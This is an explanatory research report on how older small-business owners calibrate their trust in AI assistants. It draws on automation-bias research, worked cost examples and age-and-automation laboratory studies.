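# Trust calibration and overreliance on AI assistants among older small-business users

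## What it means to trust an AI assistant the right amount

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a system and how reliable that system is on the task at hand. Much of the early research concerned pilots and plant operators, who had to decide when to leave an automatic system alone and when to step in. People who use AI assistants now face the same decision. An AI assistant here means a conversational system that uses a large language model to answer questions, draft text or carry out tasks. This report is about whether older people who run small businesses and have no technical background trust assistants the right amount, and which features of an assistant help them do so.

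A 66-year-old shop owner with four employees might ask an AI assistant whether she owes overtime to a part-timer who worked 44 hours in the week before Christmas, and how to enter it on the payroll return. The assistant gives a fluent answer in seconds. She can act on it, check the rule on the labour department's website first, or ignore it and do what she did last year. If she acts on a wrong answer, she may face a penalty and an aggrieved employee, but if she ignores a right one, she loses the help and may get the overtime wrong anyway.

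### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is what the person then does. Drawing on social psychology, they explain that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. A shop owner may trust an assistant but not use it because typing the question takes longer than phoning her sister, or she may distrust it but use it late at night because her tax return is due. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, apply this distinction to language models. They treat overreliance as a behaviour and note that people also rely on a system to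 save time or reduce their workload, whatever they think of it.

People can underestimate an aid's accuracy and still follow it when it is wrong. In an experiment that Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA, 80 undergraduates flew simulated flights, half of them with a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid's recommendations were right 94% of the time, and the students knew that it could fail but that their gauges never did. Afterwards they estimated its accuracy at about 82%. Yet on the six occasions when the gauges contradicted the aid's recommendation, they followed the aid 3.9 times on average. Nearly a quarter of them followed it all six times, and only one student never did.

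So these students trusted the aid too little, by their own estimates, and relied on it too much. They also had a joystick to work throughout, which left less attention for the gauges, and they were neither old nor in business. But the result is enough to show that a questionnaire about trust cannot stand in for a count of what people do. (The aid was still worth having: students who had it handled about 89 of 100 events correctly, against 84 for those without.)

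### Too much, too little, and on which task

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called overreliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse," terms engineers still use. For an AI assistant, overreliance means accepting output that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting or ignoring output that is right. Lee and See give examples of both from older machines. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills refused to use automatic controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

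Overreliance can come about through automation bias or automation complacency. Automation bias is following a machine's advice instead of finding and weighing information oneself, much as *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes it. The overtime question is an example. Automation complacency is monitoring a system too little because it usually works, as when an owner stops checking the invoices an assistant sorts every night. Skitka also distinguishes two kinds of error that follow. In an error of commission, a person does the wrong thing because the machine recommended it. In an error of omission, she misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm, as when an owner asks an assistant to check her payroll sheet, hears of no problems and files it with a mistake.

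Lee and See describe good trust using two properties in addition to calibration: resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large drop in the machine's performance barely lowers trust. Specificity is whether a person trusts particular functions at particular times or the system as a whole. An assistant may draft a polite reminder to a late-paying customer almost flawlessly but be unreliable on a local payroll tax. It may also have been right about a tax threshold last year and be out of date this year. An owner who trusts it equally with every task, at a level that is right on average, will trust it too little with the reminder and too much with the tax.

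### Counting the errors

Suppose the shop owner asks an assistant 100 questions over a year and it answers 90 of them correctly. She accepts 87 of the correct answers and 8 of the 10 wrong ones. She would look nearly well calibrated to anyone who compared her acceptance rate (95%) with the assistant's reliability (90%), even though she accepted most of its errors.

A baker who asks the same assistant the same questions accepts 88 right answers and 2 wrong ones. A florist has heard that assistants are wrong a tenth of the time, so rejects 10 answers at random. On average, 9 of those 10 are right.

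| | Right answers accepted (of 90) | Wrong answers accepted (of 10) | Acceptance rate | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop owner | 87 | 8 | 95% | 8 in 10 | 3 in 90 |
| Baker | 88 | 2 | 90% | 2 in 10 | 2 in 90 |
| Florist | 81 | 9 | 90% | 9 in 10 | 9 in 90 |

The baker and the florist both accept answers as often as the assistant is right, but the baker catches eight errors and the florist catches one. Because agreement rates hide this difference, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) rejects agreement with the AI as a measure of appropriate reliance, which means accepting output when it is right and rejecting or checking it when it is wrong. Eight of the 22 experiments it reviewed reported an agreement rate. That rate is misleading unless it is reported with separate counts of the two errors, accepting wrong output and rejecting correct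 output.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, go a step further and separate two faults: accepting advice too often or too seldom, and accepting it on the wrong occasions. They measure both by what the mistakes cost. Say that a wrong answer accepted costs $200 and a right answer refused costs $20 in wasted effort. The shop owner's mistakes then come to $1,660. A person who also accepted 95 answers, but chose them perfectly, would take all 90 right ones and be stuck with 5 wrong ones, at a cost of $1,000. So $1,000 of the shop owner's loss comes from accepting too much, and the other $660 from failing to tell good answers from bad. The baker loses $440 and the florist $1,980, all through failing to tell them apart. (Guo and colleagues use a more realistic yardstick, a rational judge with the same information as the person, who would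 still make some mistakes.)

This distinction matters when choosing a remedy. A general warning that assistants make mistakes might lead the shop owner to accept fewer answers. Unless it also helps her see which answers are doubtful, she could end up rejecting correct ones too, like the florist.

Overreliance percentages can also mislead because researchers divide by different things. Suppose the shop owner had formed a view on every question before she asked, and was right on 60 of the 100, including four of the ten on which the assistant was wrong. She kept her view on two of those four and gave it up on the other two. On the remaining six, she had been wrong to begin with. By the plain count, her overreliance is 8 in 10. Under what Raees and Papangelis call the appropriateness view, which counts only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed and one of them was right, it is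 2 in 4. As a share of all the questions she initially had right, it is 2 in 60.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of quiz teams with AI help, reports the last of these kinds of figure. Teams that began with the right answer dropped it for a wrong one 1.7% of the time, and teams missed 3.9% of the opportunities for help. The first figure rose above 10% when two AI systems agreed on the same wrong answer. Comparing the 1.7% with the shop owner's 80% doesn't show that quiz players are more careful, because the two figures measure different things. For an owner with a payroll question, the plain count is usually more useful, because she often has no answer of her own when she asks.

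### Whether "complacency" explains anything

When a sensible person accepts eight wrong answers out of ten, people often say she became complacent. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argue in *Human factors and folk models* that this explanation replaces one label with another without breaking the behaviour down into anything measurable, and that no observation could count against it. They have a point, because if the evidence for an operator's complacency is that she missed a failure, complacency cannot also be the reason she missed it. They add that people easily apply such notions to situations they don't fit, and they recommend that researchers study performance instead of inferred states of mind.

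Attempts to measure complacency independently have cast some doubt on the idea. Lee and See report an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who used a questionnaire designed to identify people prone to complacency. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, high scorers detected 53.4% of its failures and the others detected 18.7%, the opposite of what one would expect. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do.

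Another difficulty is that software can worsen the decisions even of people who say they mistrust it. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) reports this effect among specialists who read breast cancer screening X-rays with software that marks suspicious areas. The software reduced errors for some readers on some cases and increased them for others. The paper proposes several ways a reader might miss a cancer that don't involve complacency. False marks take time to dismiss, which leaves less time to search the rest of the image, and telling readers to be more vigilant would not remove those marks. A reader who would once have called a borderline patient back may also wait to see whether the software marks the spot, and so come to demand stronger evidence when it doesn't.

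Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens responded to the charge that their field relies on unfalsifiable folk concepts. They defended situation awareness (knowing what is going on around one), mental workload and trust as concepts that help predict how people perform with complex systems, but complacency is not among the three. A more direct way to defend the concept of complacency is to work out how much monitoring would be best and then test whether people do less. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* does this for a flight simulation by assigning a penalty to each way of dividing attention between tasks.

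That seems the right way to use "complacency". The word can describe a measured shortfall in checking, but it explains little about why the shortfall arose. Measuring a shortfall also requires first deciding how much checking is enough.

### When a check is worth making

Verification, or checking an assistant's answer against another source before acting on it, takes time, and nobody should do it for everything. By ordinary expected-cost arithmetic, a check pays when

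*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *L* the loss if the owner acts on a wrong answer, *d* the chance that the check catches the error, and *c* the cost of the check.

For the payroll return, suppose the chance *p* that the assistant is wrong is 10%, an error would cost $1,500 in penalties and corrections, and checking the official guidance would catch it 80% of the time. Checking then saves an average of 0.10 × $1,500 × 0.8 = $120. If it takes the owner half an hour that she values at $15, the check is worthwhile. It remains worthwhile until the assistant errs on fewer than about one such question in 80.

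Suppose the same assistant drafts a social media post about the spring window display. An error would cost perhaps $10, counting mild embarrassment and a correction. With the same *p* and *d*, a check is worth 80 cents. A half-hour review would waste her time, but reading the post through once may be worthwhile. If the post promises a refund or quotes a price, *L* is much larger and a more careful check is justified.

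The owner has to estimate *p*, and her estimate depends on how much she trusts the assistant. Under the rule, calibration therefore matters most where a wrong estimate would change her decision. If she believes that the assistant gets one payroll question in 100 wrong when the truth is one in ten, the check looks worth only $12, and she skips it when she should do it. With the window display, the half-hour review would be worth only $8 even if she were certain that the post contained an error. She should skip that review whatever her estimate of *p*, so misplaced trust does no harm there.

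The quality of the check matters as much as her willingness to make it. If she only rereads the answer to see whether it sounds right, and this catches one error in 20, the check is worth $7.50, which does not justify spending half an hour on it. The formula also leaves out the harm done when a check leads her to discard a right answer, as could happen if she misreads the official guidance.

An owner who follows the rule will occasionally publish a post with a mistake. Anyone who counts accepted errors will score that as overreliance, even though her decision not to check was reasonable. Some evidence suggests that people weigh these things without calculating them explicitly. Raees and Papangelis cite research in which people overrelied less when a correct answer mattered a lot to them, as with an email to a boss, than when it mattered little, as with judging the mood of a tweet.

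### What is different about a small owner, and who counts as older

A small-business owner often has no colleague to ask, no accountant on call and no IT staff. The checks she can make are slower and weaker than a payroll department's, which raises *c* and lowers *d* in the rule. A sole proprietor also usually answers for the firm's debts and penalties out of her own pocket, which raises *L*. Checking is therefore worth more to her but harder to do. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or online workers hired for small tasks, and about half of the studies acknowledged this limitation or a mismatch between the tasks and the participants' expertise or stakes. People who lose little by a wrong answer have little reason to check it, so such experiments may overstate how often an owner with her own money at risk would let an error through.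 They may also understate it where participants had a ready way to check and an owner would not.

"Older" has no fixed meaning in this research. Studies set the threshold anywhere from 50 to 65, so a 58-year-old owner may count as older in one study but not in another. Trust also may not consistently rise or fall with age. *When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor*, Yarza Navarro-Schär's 2026 MIT AgeLab paper on medical chatbots, leaves open how overtrust and undertrust vary across the lifespan and whether older and younger users need different help calibrating their trust.

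## Why age might change how people judge a machine's advice

The evidence is mixed on whether age makes people more trusting of machines or more wary of them. Rovira, McLaughlin and colleagues (2019), in *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles*, cite a survey in which 41% of older adults, compared with 21% of younger ones, said they would be very concerned about riding in fully self-driving cars if there were no other kind. They also cite experiments in which older adults trusted simpler driving aids more than younger adults did.

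Psychologists have proposed more specific mechanisms. Several could affect the shop owner with the overtime question at once, some in opposite directions. Separating them is useful only if each could be tested and found wrong.

### Working memory and speed

Working memory is the ability to hold a few things in mind while using them, and processing speed is how fast a person does simple mental tasks. Winter, Dale and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Aging Revisited*, compared 1,660 American adults in 11 age groups on a standard intelligence test. After adjusting for education, they measured how many standard deviations each group fell below the best-scoring one (a standard deviation is 15 points on this test).

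| Shortfall from the best-scoring age group | Ages 55–64 | Ages 65–69 | Ages 75–79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing speed | 0.84 | 1.01 | 1.51 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1.11 |
| Working memory | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Verbal ability | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

At the shop owner's age, the typical shortfall in speed is about three times the shortfall in working memory, and verbal ability is almost unchanged.

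Suppose a business owner's AI assistant misstates a sick-pay rule in March and gives an old filing date in June. To calibrate her trust, she has to learn that both answers were wrong, remember that both concerned payroll, and then trust the assistant less with payroll but not with reminder letters. Rovira and colleagues suggest that people with less working memory find it harder to use a machine's past failures to update their picture of what it can do. Such people may also struggle to think of an alternative once they suspect a failure. The working-memory explanation seems most plausible for an aid that fails several times in an hour, because remembering in June what went wrong in March depends mainly on long-term memory.

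Weaker working memory does not always lead to poorer use of an imperfect aid. *They Can Take a Hint* reports experiments in which people made recognition judgements with the help of cues, which in one experiment were right 75% of the time. The older adults scored lower than the younger adults on a demanding memory-span test, but the cues improved both groups' accuracy by about the same amount. A hint about whether something is familiar is much simpler than a paragraph of advice about overtime, but the result shows that older people can use unreliable help well.

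If memory is the problem, showing users an on-screen list of the assistant's past mistakes should help older users more than younger ones. If the age gap stays just as wide when everyone has the list, something else is causing it.

### Cognitive offloading

Cognitive offloading is using an outside aid, such as a shopping list, a phone alarm or an AI assistant, to reduce the mental work of a task. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) based their main prediction about age on this idea in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*. They expected people aged 65 and over, especially those who scored low on cognitive tests, to change their judgements more readily than people under 31 when a chatbot argued against them.

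Older adults may offload more than younger adults without offloading too much. In *Optimal Cognitive Offloading*, Tsai and colleagues (2023) gave 88 younger and older adults a memory task in which they earned the full reward for an item if they relied on memory and a smaller one if they used a reminder. Suppose the full reward is 10 points and the smaller one is 6. Someone who remembers half the items unaided averages 5 points and should use reminders, while someone who remembers 80% averages 8 and should not. The older adults used more reminders, but they also had poorer memories. Compared with the best strategy for each person, the older adults undervalued reminders and the younger adults overvalued them.

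So a 66-year-old owner might consult an assistant more often than her son does and still consult it less than would benefit her. The comparison with reminders is limited, though, because an assistant can give wrong advice, while a reminder repeats what the person already meant to do.

Age may also affect what people hand over. Murphy and Castel (2023) found that older adults tended to offload information that mattered to them personally, while younger adults tended to offload information with a high objective value. Writing down important information protects it, but handing over an important judgement might not. *The benefits and potential costs of cognitive offloading* (2025) explains that people who unexpectedly lose their notes do worse than people who relied on memory all along, so an owner who stops keeping track of the payroll rules herself also risks being worse off if she loses access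 to the assistant.

If offloading explains an age gap in overreliance, people with weaker memories should accept more answers without checking them, whatever their age, and even more when they have a lot to keep in mind. If acceptance is related to neither memory nor how much people have to keep in mind, offloading doesn't explain the gap.

### Saving effort for what matters

Hess (2014), in *Selective Engagement of Cognitive Resources*, argues that hard thinking takes more effort and causes more fatigue as people age, so they become choosier about when to do it. They are less drawn to demanding activities for their own sake and care more about whether a task is relevant to their own lives.

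Hess's claim implies that the cost of checking an answer rises with age, so an older owner should check only when a mistake would be more expensive. Suppose the time and effort of a check are worth $15 to a 35-year-old owner and $30 to a 66-year-old. If an answer has a 10% chance of being wrong and a check catches 80% of errors, the younger owner should check whenever a mistake would cost more than $187.50, and the older owner only when it would cost more than $375. Only the younger owner would check when a mistake would cost $250, but both would check the payroll return, where an error costs $1,500. An experimenter who used only small stakes would record more overreliance in the older owner, even though both had judged the assistant's reliability correctly.

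Some evidence supports the theory. In *Aging and selective engagement*, Hess and colleagues had adults of different ages read descriptions of two people and decide who was better suited to a job. Making participants more accountable for the decision affected memory for the details more in older adults than in younger ones. *They Cannot, They Will Not, or We Are Asking the Wrong Questions* cites studies in which age differences in recognising emotions and judging people disappeared once participants knew they would have to justify their answers.

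Other results fit less well. In *Age differences in motivation drive performance during the sustained attention to response task*, experimenters adjusted the difficulty of an attention test until both age groups were 92% accurate. When they then offered incentives, the younger adults improved more. The older adults had reported higher motivation beforehand, so perhaps they were already trying their hardest, as laboratory volunteers may well do. A meta-analysis, *Aging and Economic Preferences*, found no significant overall effect of age on willingness to make an effort. It found some sign of an effect for mental effort, but it drew on few studies.

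The theory is also easy to fit to opposite results. Tamura and colleagues first used it to predict that older adults would be *less* likely to accept a chatbot's counterargument, since weighing it and admitting a mistake takes effort. When older adults instead shifted further than younger ones in one of two dilemmas, the researchers cited the same tendency to save effort as a reason for leaning on the chatbot. Both readings are reasonable, because the easy option may be to keep one's own view or to adopt the assistant's. The theory predicts more firmly that the age gap should be wide on trivial questions and narrow on high-stakes ones. If higher stakes increase checking equally among younger and older people, the theory does not explain the gap.

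### Positive and social information

Carstensen's socioemotional selectivity theory describes how people change as they come to see their remaining time as limited. According to a commentary on *Risky decision-making is associated with residential choice in healthy older adults*, the theory is that they care more about meaningful emotional experiences and less about expanding their horizons, and that they pay attention to and remember positive information more often.

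The shop owner might therefore trust an assistant more than her son would if it compliments her question and calls her payroll plan sensible. She might also remember the reassurance better than the warning that follows it. But according to the theory, older adults put familiar, close people first, and an assistant is not one of them, so she might equally phone her sister instead. Human-like cues, such as a voice or a name, might lead her to favor the assistant if they make it feel like company.

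According to *Selective Control of Attention Supports the Positivity Effect in Aging*, older people favour positive information when they have mental resources to spare. If this explains how they respond to an assistant's warm tone, the tone should sway them more than younger people on a quiet evening, and this age difference should disappear when the shop is full. If warmth has the same effect at every age, a general weakness for flattery could explain it without the theory.

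### What an experienced owner already knows

Decades of knowledge could make an older owner harder to mislead. People tend to find a statement more believable when they have seen it before, because it is easier to process. In *Competing cues*, Brashier, Umanath and colleagues (2017) had people read statements that contradicted what they already knew, and found that older adults relied on their knowledge even when the statements felt easy to process. An assistant's wrong answers are as easy to read as its right ones, so knowledge might also protect older owners from being misled by them, although clear writing may not affect belief in the same way as repetition.

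An upholsterer with 40 years in the trade will see at once that an assistant is wrong if it says two metres of fabric will cover a wing chair, but she may be no better than a beginner at spotting a mistake about a new sales tax rule. Catching errors can itself cause underreliance. *Learning From the Slips of Others* explains that people notice a machine's mistakes more on tasks they can easily do themselves, and that the first failure they see strongly affects how they treat the machine afterwards. After seeing the fabric error, the upholsterer may stop asking the assistant about anything, even subjects on which it is better informed than she is. *Understanding Is Key* describes a related pattern in simulations of a pasteurisation plant, where operators with more confidence in themselves than in the automation tended to do the job by hand.

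Knowledge also goes out of date. An owner who remembers last year's tax threshold may take this year's correct figure for a mistake. In their review of research on health advice, Chen, Qian and Zhao (*Empowerment or disempowerment?*, 2026) note that people may question accurate information when it conflicts with their expectations.

If trade knowledge is what matters, long-standing owners should catch more errors than newcomers in advice about their own trade, but not in advice on other subjects. Years in the trade should be a better predictor than age, so a 62-year-old who opened her first shop last spring should do no better than a 30-year-old who did the same.

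### Inexperience with AI, and the year a person was born

Older adults have often used AI less, which could by itself explain much of any age difference in how people judge its advice. In Tamura and colleagues' sample, 84% of the younger adults had used a large language model before, compared with 12% of the older ones. The two groups did not differ in their general trust in AI. Neither that trust nor previous use predicted who reversed a judgement, but this was a weak test of the effect of experience, because only nine older participants had any and the researchers recorded it only as a yes or no. Inexperience could lead someone either to treat a chatbot as an authority or to be suspicious of it.

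Researchers have had a similar debate about why older Americans shared more false news. Brashier and Schacter (2020), in *Aging in an Era of Fake News*, argue that cognitive decline cannot fully explain it, and point to greater general trust and unfamiliarity with social media. Lyons and colleagues (2024) call the evidence for digital-skills explanations mixed, because older adults in laboratory studies are no more likely than younger ones to believe false stories. People who know how to use a tool also may not be able to judge its output. Chen and colleagues describe a new generation of older adults, better educated and more used to digital devices, who can use generative AI but can't necessarily tell when its health advice is wrong.

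Inexperience with AI depends partly on a person's birth cohort, the people born around the same time. A study done at one date cannot separate the effect of cohort from that of ageing, however many people it recruits. Suppose trust rises by *a* points for each year of age and by *b* points for each later year of birth. In a 2026 study, someone a year older was also born a year earlier, so the study can measure only *a* − *b*. If 70-year-olds score 8 points above 30-year-olds, *a* − *b* is 0.2. Either ageing alone (*a* = 0.2, *b* = 0) or birth year alone (*a* = 0, *b* = −0.2) would produce that result.

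Cohorts change quickly. Among the Americans who took the intelligence test in 2007, 36% of those aged 75 to 79 had attended college, compared with 60% in the 2023 group that Winter and colleagues analysed. The researchers could adjust for education, but other differences between generations are harder to measure. A single-date study also leaves out people who have died or become too ill to take part, as *Two-Year Follow-Up Study of the Relationship Between Brain Structure and Cognitive Control* points out. Samples of older business owners are even more selective, because those still trading at 70 are the ones whose health and firms have lasted.

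Studies that follow the same people over time avoid comparing generations. They generally show less decline than studies done at a single date, with most abilities holding up until the 60s or later, according to *Individual Differences in Developmental Change*. But generational differences don't account for all of the decline. In *Longitudinal Changes in Auditory and Cognitive Function in Middle-Aged and Older Adults*, the same people did worse on every measure of working memory and processing speed after nine years. Trust in AI is difficult to study this way because the assistants will change as much as their users. It is more practical to test inexperience, the suspected cause, directly by giving beginners of all ages the same practice with the same assistant and telling them when it was wrong. If an age gap remained, that would count against inexperience as the explanation.

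### Models of who uses technology

Much of the research on older people and technology is about whether they will use a tool at all. Under the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis introduced in 1989, people intend to use a tool if they find it useful and easy to use, and that intention leads to use. In its successor, the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT), there are four main influences on use: how much people expect the tool to help, how much effort they expect it to take, whether those around them encourage it, and whether they have the equipment and support. For a shop owner, these might be an evening saved on payroll, the trouble of learning to phrase a question, a recommendation from her trade association, and someone to call when the tool goes wrong. A sole proprietor both chooses the software and uses it, so her own expectations count for more than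 they would in a large company, where one person may choose it and another use it.

*Factors influencing older adults' adoption of AI voice assistants* (Li and Wei, 2025) applied an extended version of UTAUT, a model of technology acceptance, to a survey of 413 people aged 60 and over in Shanxi Province, China. People were more inclined to use a voice assistant if they expected it to be helpful, had the necessary support and found it trustworthy, and less inclined if they expected it to take effort. Encouragement from others made them see it as more trustworthy but did not directly affect their intention to use it.

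In a model of this kind, more trust counts as better because it leads to more use, whether or not the assistant deserves it. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* explains that researchers need independent evidence of how well a system performs to assess calibration directly, though the study itself had to rely on users' own opinions of how well their trust matched the system. The shop owner, the baker and the florist who each asked an assistant 100 questions could all give the same answers to a UTAUT questionnaire, even though the florist's mistakes cost more than four times as much as the baker's.

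The models are still useful for one kind of underreliance, because the four influences may help explain why some owners never open an assistant and so get none of its right answers.

### The owner's working day

The pressures of running a small firm could produce what looks like an effect of age. A slower reader takes longer to check an answer, so she can make fewer checks before a filing deadline. Interruptions may add little to this difference. Forsberg, Belletier and colleagues (2025), in *Different measures of working memory decline at different rates across adult ageing*, tested 539 people aged 15 to 90, who had to remember a string of letters while judging whether a bar would fit through a gap. Doing both at once lowered performance least among the youngest adults, but the drop did not grow from about 35 onwards. If the same holds in a shop, a customer at the counter should disrupt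 a 66-year-old's checking little more than a 40-year-old's, relative to how well each checks when undisturbed.

An owner who works alone has nobody to remind her that the assistant once got sick pay wrong, or to ask her to justify her decisions. Risking her own money may make her as careful as answering to a boss would, unless a penalty arrives so late that she never connects it with the assistant's answer. Older owners may also differ from younger ones in how long they have been in business and how much help they have. A researcher who records only the owners' ages will attribute the effects of these differences to age.

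Almost every explanation here could account for a finding that older adults accept more wrong answers. They differ in their predictions about when the age gap should appear and when it should close.

| Explanation | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker working memory, slower processing | A list of past errors and unlimited time narrow the gap | The gap stays as wide |
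| Cognitive offloading | People with weaker memories accept more unchecked answers, especially under heavy mental load | Acceptance is unrelated to memory or load |
| Selective engagement | The gap is wide on trivial questions and narrow on costly ones | Higher stakes increase younger people's checking as much or more |
| Socioemotional selectivity | A warm tone sways older users more, but only when they are not busy | Warmth has the same effect at every age |
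| Trade knowledge | Long-standing owners catch more errors, but only in their own trade | They catch no more than newcomers do |
| Inexperience with AI | Equal practice and feedback close the gap | The gap persists |
| The owner's circumstances | The gap closes among owners with equal time, help and years in trade | The gap persists |

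## Laboratory studies of age and automation before chatbots

Before chatbots, psychologists studied age and reliance on machines by giving younger and older adults a simulated job and an imperfect automatic aid. In the usual design, a participant does two or three tasks at once. One needs constant attention, such as keeping a drifting marker inside a box. The aid handles or advises on another, such as watching gauges for faults, and the experimenter programs it to fail at chosen moments. The participant can catch a failure by looking at the gauges herself, but the marker drifts while she looks. Without the marker task, she could watch the gauges all the time and would hardly need the aid. Researchers count the failures she misses, often record how many times she looks at the gauges, and may ask how much she trusted the aid.

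Many of these aids are alarms, and people can depend on an alarm in two ways. Mayer, Rogers and Fisk (2009), in *Understanding Technology Acceptance*, give the example of a car that warns of vehicles in the driver's blind spot. The driver complies with the alarm if she returns to her lane when it sounds, and relies on it if she changes lanes without looking because it is silent. Compliance can lead to mistakes when the alarm is false, and reliance can when the alarm misses a danger.

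### Complacency among busy people

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) set the pattern for much of this research. Volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the gauges. Those whose system was equally reliable throughout caught far fewer of its failures than those whose system alternated between more and less reliable periods. When volunteers had only the gauges to watch, they caught failures well with either system. So people missed failures when they were busy with other tasks and the system's performance gave them no new reason to check it.

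According to Ho, Kiff and colleagues in *A Model of Trust and Reliance of Automation Technology for Older Users*, Vincenzi and Mouloua gave older and younger adults a similar simulation with all three tasks. Both groups were worse at detecting failures when the automation was highly reliable, and the older adults were worse than the younger ones. Hardy and colleagues used only two of the tasks and found no age difference.

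### Following a faulty medication reminder

Ho, Wheatley and Scialfa (2005) tested something closer to an AI assistant, because their aid gave instructions. In a simulation, a computer reminded participants which medications to take, when, and how much, but sometimes it skipped a dose or gave the wrong amount. They reported that older adults trusted the system more than younger adults did, and more often missed doses when no reminder came and took wrong doses when the computer recommended them. These mistakes were more common when the system was usually right, but they were still frequent when it was right only 67.5% of the time.

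The older adults made these mistakes even though they monitored the system more than the younger adults did. Ho and colleagues suggest that people with weaker working memories have to look more often because they forget what they saw, and that each look helps them less because they don't clearly remember the correct regimen to compare it with. The shop owner with the overtime question would have the same trouble if she didn't know the rule. McBride, Rogers and Fisk describe managing an automation error as detecting, understanding and correcting it, and looking at the screen is only the start of detecting it.

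Ho and colleagues worked at Honeywell, which installed a monitoring and reminder system in the homes of 11 older people for several months in 2003. Most of them kept checking its reports every day, though they didn't have to. Some complained of errors when the system was working as designed. One woman took a pill half an hour early, which was a minute outside the permitted window, so she still got a reminder. At least one client said she didn't trust the system. An aid can therefore lose an older user's trust without making a mistake if the user doesn't know the rule it follows.

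Ho and colleagues favour making aids for older users as close to 100% reliable as possible, even at the risk of some complacency. A more reliable aid can be safer even if its user catches a smaller share of its errors. If an aid makes 10 errors in 100 and the user catches half, five get through. If another makes two errors in 100 and the user catches neither, two get through, so the second aid is safer unless its remaining errors are much more serious.

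### Deer on a simulated farm

*Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance on an Automated Aid* (Sanchez, 2006) compared 60 people aged 18 to 24 with 60 aged 65 to 75 on a simulated harvester. Sanchez and colleagues published the work in 2014. For an hour, participants used the arrow keys to keep a square away from the edges of a box while looking out for deer. They could see the field only while holding down the space bar, which disabled the arrow keys. An indicator turned red for 15 seconds when it detected a deer, and participants then pressed another key to steer around it. Each time they hit a deer or swerved at a false alarm, they lost an acre and saw the word "COLLISION".

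Sanchez divided the hour into 240 intervals of 15 seconds, and the indicator was wrong in 11 of them, making it 95.4% accurate. For half of the participants, the first ten errors were false alarms and the last was a miss. For the other half, the first ten were misses and the last was a false alarm. Catching the errors took very different amounts of work in the two versions. All participants heard beforehand that the system was "very reliable, but not perfect."

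| | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 60, of which 10 were false | 51, of which 1 was false |
| Silent intervals | 180, of which 1 hid a deer | 189, of which 10 hid a deer |
| When to look to catch the ten similar errors | At every alarm | In every silent interval |
| Looks for each error caught | 6 | About 19 |

Both age groups learned roughly when to look. People whose indicator gave false alarms looked more when it turned red, and people whose indicator missed deer looked more when it was silent. But the older adults took longer to adjust. When the indicator missed deer at intervals throughout the hour, younger adults began to accept its alarms without looking after about 30 minutes. Most older adults kept checking, although every alarm had been right until the last two minutes. Older adults learned to accept the alarms if the indicator had worked perfectly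 for the first half hour before it began to miss deer.

The older adults also said they trusted the indicator more and gave higher estimates of its reliability, except when its errors came in the second half of the hour. Since most participants underestimated its reliability, the older adults' estimates were probably more accurate. Yet they checked alarms more often than the younger adults did.

Despite the extra checking, older adults had more collisions and let the square reach the edge more often than younger adults did. They also overlooked a larger share of the deer when the indicator's errors were mostly misses, but not when they were mostly false alarms. That makes sense if each look takes more effort for older participants, because catching a miss required about three times as many looks.

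Participants caught 54% of the earlier errors, but only 12.1% of all participants caught the last one. They had learned to watch for either false alarms or misses, and the last error was the other kind. Learning how the machine usually failed helped them catch those errors but did not prepare them for a different kind.

Sanchez also tested 20 young men with experience operating farm vehicles. They checked alarms more than the younger adults without that experience did, though the two groups gave similar trust ratings. Sanchez suggests that farmers may take one error as a sign of a lasting fault, or think of the consequences of a real collision at harvest time. The groups also differed in age and cognitive test scores, so farm experience may not be the cause.

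These farmers are the closest this research comes to small-business owners, but they were aged 19 to 29. Mayer and colleagues put the average age of American farmers at 54.3, with 61% of them over 55. The experiment did not test anyone who was both old and experienced, so it does not show whether an older farmer would combine the young farmers' caution with the older city dwellers' slower adjustment.

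### Costs, expectations and the number of tasks

Ezer, Fisk and Rogers (2008) examined whether the cost of errors explains age differences in reliance on a decision aid. Older and younger adults did not differ significantly in how much they relied on it, though costs seemed to affect the two groups differently.

What people hear about an aid beforehand also matters, at least for a while. Mayer and colleagues had participants receive packages and dispatch trucks in a simulated warehouse with an automated aid. Slightly different descriptions of the aid changed how much people depended on it at first, but the effect faded as they used it. Younger and older adults behaved very similarly, although the older adults complied with the alarms and relied on silence somewhat more. McBride, Rogers and Fisk (2011) found the same tendency, as Pak, Rovira and colleagues (2016) note in *Does the domain of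 technology impact user trust?*

### How much people say they trust a machine

Other researchers have asked people to rate their trust in machines they only read about. Pak and colleagues had military cadets, students and 36 older adults read 16 short stories about technology in consumer electronics, banking, transport and health. The machine worked in some stories and failed in others. In one, a ranch owner's weather radio is supposed to warn him of storms within 15 miles but sounds an alarm for a storm more than 500 miles away.

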